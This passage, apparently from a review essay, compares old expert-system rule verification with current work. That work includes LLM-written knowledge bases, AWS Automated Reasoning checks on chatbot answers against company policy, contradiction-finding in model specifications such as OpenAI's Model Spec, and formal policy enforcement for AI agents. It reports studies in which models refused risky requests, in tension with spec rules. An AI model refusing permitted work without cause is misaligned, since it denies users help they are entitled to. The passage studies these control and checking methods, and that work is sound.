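Differences in vocabulary may have made some of the older work harder to find. Ashmore and colleagues point out that in machine learning, "validation" usually means the developers' own repeated checks during training, which they use to adjust the training procedure. Someone who searched the machine learning literature for "validation" would mostly have found these checks rather than validation in the older sense.

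The 2021 survey by Batarseh and colleagues shows that the older work was not hard to find. They included expert systems in their search and listed papers from both periods together. But their scoring system favors recent work. A paper can earn up to ten points, including one each for reporting successful results, declaring the method a success, and providing a data set. A 1985 paper on a rule checker would lose the point for a data set, which few people provided then. All 16 papers that scored nine or ten date from 2016 or later, and none is about expert systems.

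## Written rules and specifications for language models

Rule checkers mostly fell out of use in AI when people stopped writing rules. Large language models have given people reasons to write rules again. Developers use the models to write rule bases, check the models' answers against rules from company policies, and publish long documents about how a model should behave. Any of these sets of rules can contain contradictions or gaps.

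### Rule bases that a language model writes

XCON's first 250 rules took three person-months to write. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) describes a program that can extract about 25,000 facts from the language model GPT-4.1 in an hour, for about $10. The user names a topic, such as Plato. The program asks the model for related concepts and the relations between them, then asks the same about each new concept until it reaches a chosen depth. It writes the answers in Prolog, the language EVA used, so an expert can read and correct them.

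They checked the results in three ways. First, they ran the program on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy and looked up ten random lines from each knowledge base in encyclopedias and academic sources. Two of the 250 lines from Claude Sonnet 3.7 were wrong, as was one from GPT-4.1. Second, they compared 76 facts with Wikidata, a public database. Only 36 matched, but most of the 26 apparent contradictions came from looking up the wrong entry, such as the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. Third, they loaded 25 more knowledge bases into a Prolog engine and confirmed that each one ran.

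The accuracy is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Some of the sampled lines were Prolog housekeeping rather than facts, and a statement that two concepts are "related" is hard to get wrong. Even at 99.2 percent accuracy, a knowledge base of 25,000 facts would contain about 200 errors, and a small random sample would miss nearly all of them.

The program tests for only one of the four anomalies, redundancy, and only in its simplest form, by deleting duplicate facts. It does not test for missing answers, and it would accept two different birth years for Plato, a conflict that one declared constraint would catch. It queries each concept no more than once, which keeps the querying from looping, but two concepts in the finished knowledge base can still imply each other. One of Claude's two errors was a recursive relation, found by chance in the sample.

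Garrido-Merchán and Puente cite an article on XCON but no work on checking expert systems. They also describe XCON as a Prolog program, but it was written in OPS5. The older checking methods would have helped them only in part, because their program writes mostly plain facts, with few chains of rules for a tool like COVER to search.

Some other projects do look for conflicts. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) presents a system that turns policy documents into rules, merges duplicates, and uses a solver to find rules that require and forbid the same thing in overlapping circumstances. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of logical statements true. The system in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) discards any rule whose source passage it can't find in the original document, and looks for passages that should have produced a rule but didn't. Builders of expert systems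 could rarely check their rules against a source text in this way, because most of their knowledge came from interviews.

### Checking answers against a company's policy

An airline's chatbot might promise a refund that the airline's policy doesn't allow. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service to catch such mistakes, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

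1. A language model translates each passage of the policy into variables and logical rules.
2. The system merges variables that mean the same thing, and people can then correct the rules.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into those variables.
4. A solver compares the three translations. Unless they agree, the system normally reports the text as ambiguous.
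5. If they agree, the solver works out whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on something nobody mentioned.

The solver can find cases that are easy to overlook. In one example, a park charges a senior $35.75 in the low season, and a visitor with $35.40 asks whether that is enough. Two Claude models accepted the answer "no". The solver found that the visitor could buy $15 of park credit for $9, which reduces the discount but lowers the total cost to $35.34.

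The logic in step 5 is reliable, but the translations may not be. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that if a variable's description doesn't specify months, a model may not convert "2 years" to 24. A translation can also leave something out. If a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late, and no variable records whether a note is fake, the system may approve the claim. Using three models helps only when they don't all make the same mistake.

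An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each. Nobody had corrected the translated rules.

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4 percent, meaning that 0.6 percent of all decisions (10 of 1,689) were wrong approvals. A system that never approved anything would score 100 percent, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. A customer who sees an approval would care more that 10 of the 179 approvals, or about one in 18, were wrong. O'Keefe and O'Leary's bankruptcy example had the same problem. The system also withheld approval from 85 percent of the correct answers, which An and colleagues consider acceptable in regulated industries, where a chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person.

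Correcting the rules by hand improves the results. For one airline's refund policy, several person-hours of corrections raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. Only about a third of these tests were held out, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

AWS also checks the rules themselves. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example with two rules:

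- Full-time employees are eligible for leave.
- Employees with six months of service or less are not eligible.

The two rules contradict each other for a full-time employee with three months of service. KB-Reducer would have reported this too, because the conditions of the two rules can both be true at once. The service also lists variables that no rule uses, much as CHECK listed unused conclusions. AWS says that circular rules and uncovered combinations of conditions cause problems, but its automatic report lists neither. An uncovered combination does less harm here than in ONCOCIN, because the system will usually report that the answer depends on missing information.

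The airline's policy said that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but another section listed exceptions, including passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The translation turned the general statement and the exception into two rules of equal standing, which contradicted each other. The ONCOCIN team had planned for this kind of conflict and used default rules to avoid it.

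In their review of related work, An and colleagues discuss languages for writing laws as code and other systems that combine language models with logic, but not expert systems. So although AWS offers several of the old checks, they probably came from general research on automated reasoning rather than from the expert-system verification community.

### Contradictions in a model's specification

Some developers publish a document that sets out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Developers use these documents to train and evaluate models, so a contradiction in a document can affect both training and evaluation.

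KB-Reducer found contradictions by comparing labels, which listed the inputs behind each conclusion. Nobody can compute a label for an instruction such as "assume best intentions", because nobody can list the situations in which it applies. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues therefore looked for contradictions indirectly, by giving models difficult requests and comparing their answers (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025).

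Researchers started with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that set the two values against each other, along with two versions that each leaned toward one side. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. More than 410,000 requests remained after the researchers removed the unusable ones.

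Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value, and the standard deviation of the twelve scores measured the disagreement. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues then took samples of 1,000 requests and had three language models judge, by majority vote, whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec.

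| Requests | All five models complied | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all of them fail, there may be no answer that complies. This was the case for some requests for risky information, where refusing went against the instruction to assume good intentions and answering went against the safety rules. But all five models might also have made mistakes on a hard request. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.42). They disagreed, for example, about whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution at a parent's request is factually accurate.

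The study also found something like deficiency. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defense, every OpenAI model declined, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed all the answers, so the Model Spec gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones. The comparison is inexact because a deficient rule base gives no answer, while the Model Spec allowed several, and OpenAI may have intended to allow them.

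Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that models may disagree because of their training rather than because of the document, and that a contradiction stays hidden if all the models resolve it the same way. They checked the text of the Model Spec directly. They divided it into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behavior, which gives more than 80,000 possible pairs. To avoid checking every pair, they sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups, much as the ONCOCIN checker had grouped rules by context. They compared only rules of equal authority, since the Model Spec already states which level of rule takes precedence.

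For each group, a language model looked for two rules that no behavior could satisfy together. It had to describe a specific situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. The model produced 13 reports, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. The total cost was about $56. When the researchers stopped requiring evidence, they got 221 reports but only three confirmed contradictions.

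One of the five inconsistencies concerns a user who asks the model to add comments to a piece of code and return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires that code should run. If the user's code contains a syntax error, the model can't obey both. Another of the five is doubtful because it does not meet the researchers' own definition of an inconsistency. One rule *permits* polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, so a model can obey both by withholding the reassurance.

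That definition is nearly the same as Preece and Shinghal's definition of conflict, with "situation" in place of "environment". Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues cite any work on checking expert systems, and Xie and colleagues believe theirs is the first method to find inconsistencies in a model specification directly. That may well be true of model specifications, but the conflict check is a reinvention. Their method can also read ordinary English, which KB-Reducer could not, but it cannot guarantee finding every conflict. The fifth and last attempt still added reports, so a sixth might have found more. The method also considers rules two at a time, so it could miss a contradiction that arises only when three are combined.

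### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

In the 1990s, proving even that a program would never overload a grocery bag took researchers a great deal of effort. Language models can now write such proofs, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the model. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a policy into a formal specification, then writes a program that checks an AI agent's behavior against it, with a Lean proof that the program matches the specification. This removes much of the effort that verification used to take. The proof covers only the checking program, not the neural network that controls the agent.

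Someone still has to get the specification right, and an example on AWS's troubleshooting page unintentionally shows how hard this is. In the example, a company requires 12 months of service for parental leave, and the page suggests a rule that refuses leave to full-time employees with 12 months or less. An employee with exactly 12 months meets the requirement but would be refused leave under the rule. Lean would accept a proof that a program follows this rule, because the proof doesn't test whether the rule matches the company's requirement.

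In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose translating a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checking whether the two logical versions agree. This catches many kinds of mistake, but probably not this one, because "more than 12 months" entered in the first translation and would survive the round trip unchanged. In June 2026, AWS announced a service that revises a policy's rules until they pass the customer's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*). It would fix the error only if the tests included an employee with exactly 12 months, the kind of borderline case that testers of expert systems tried to include.

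Sometimes the source doesn't contain the answer. The airline's policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. Only the airline can decide that. Ambiguity is common even in data prepared for this purpose. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system that translates sentences into logic, reports removing 48 percent of the examples in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and some inconsistencies.

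Proofs that are easy to produce are therefore most useful for requirements short enough for a person to read and check, such as Rushby's minimum requirements. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes checks for contradictory and redundant rules in an agent's policy, but warns that if the policy permits an unsafe action, the enforcement system will permit it too.

### Whether the valuable abilities can be written down

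*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues that readable rules can never capture what makes language models valuable. Cheng offers a proof by contradiction. If a set of readable rules fully described a language model, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems have historically been weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are the ones outside the rules, and compares them to the skill of a master butcher who can't explain each cut.

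History supports part of this. Michie found that the more complex a skill was, the less of it experts could put into words, and nobody has written rules that hold a conversation as well as a language model does. But people wrote the rules of most 1980s expert systems by hand, and even XCON, one of the large ones, had only about 6,200 in 1987. The weakness of these systems reflects what people managed to write down and doesn't establish a limit on every possible set of rules. In the soybean experiment, readable rules that a program had learned from examples did better than the experts' own rules, so at least for the 15 diseases it covered, rules could capture some of what the experts couldn't put into words.

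The proof also does not fully support the conclusion. Even if no set of rules covers everything a language model can do, rules may still cover some of its valuable abilities. For example, rules can describe how to work out a refund correctly, which is valuable to an airline and its passengers.

Even if Cheng is right about abilities, people can still write rules about results. The program that checked the balance of a loaded aircraft, for example, could not have planned the load. Cheng recommends external limits on what a model can do, such as permission controls, because nobody can see whether its training has worked. The argument applies mainly to attempts to extract all of a model's expertise into Prolog, and hardly at all to a rule that stops an agent from deleting a customer's records.
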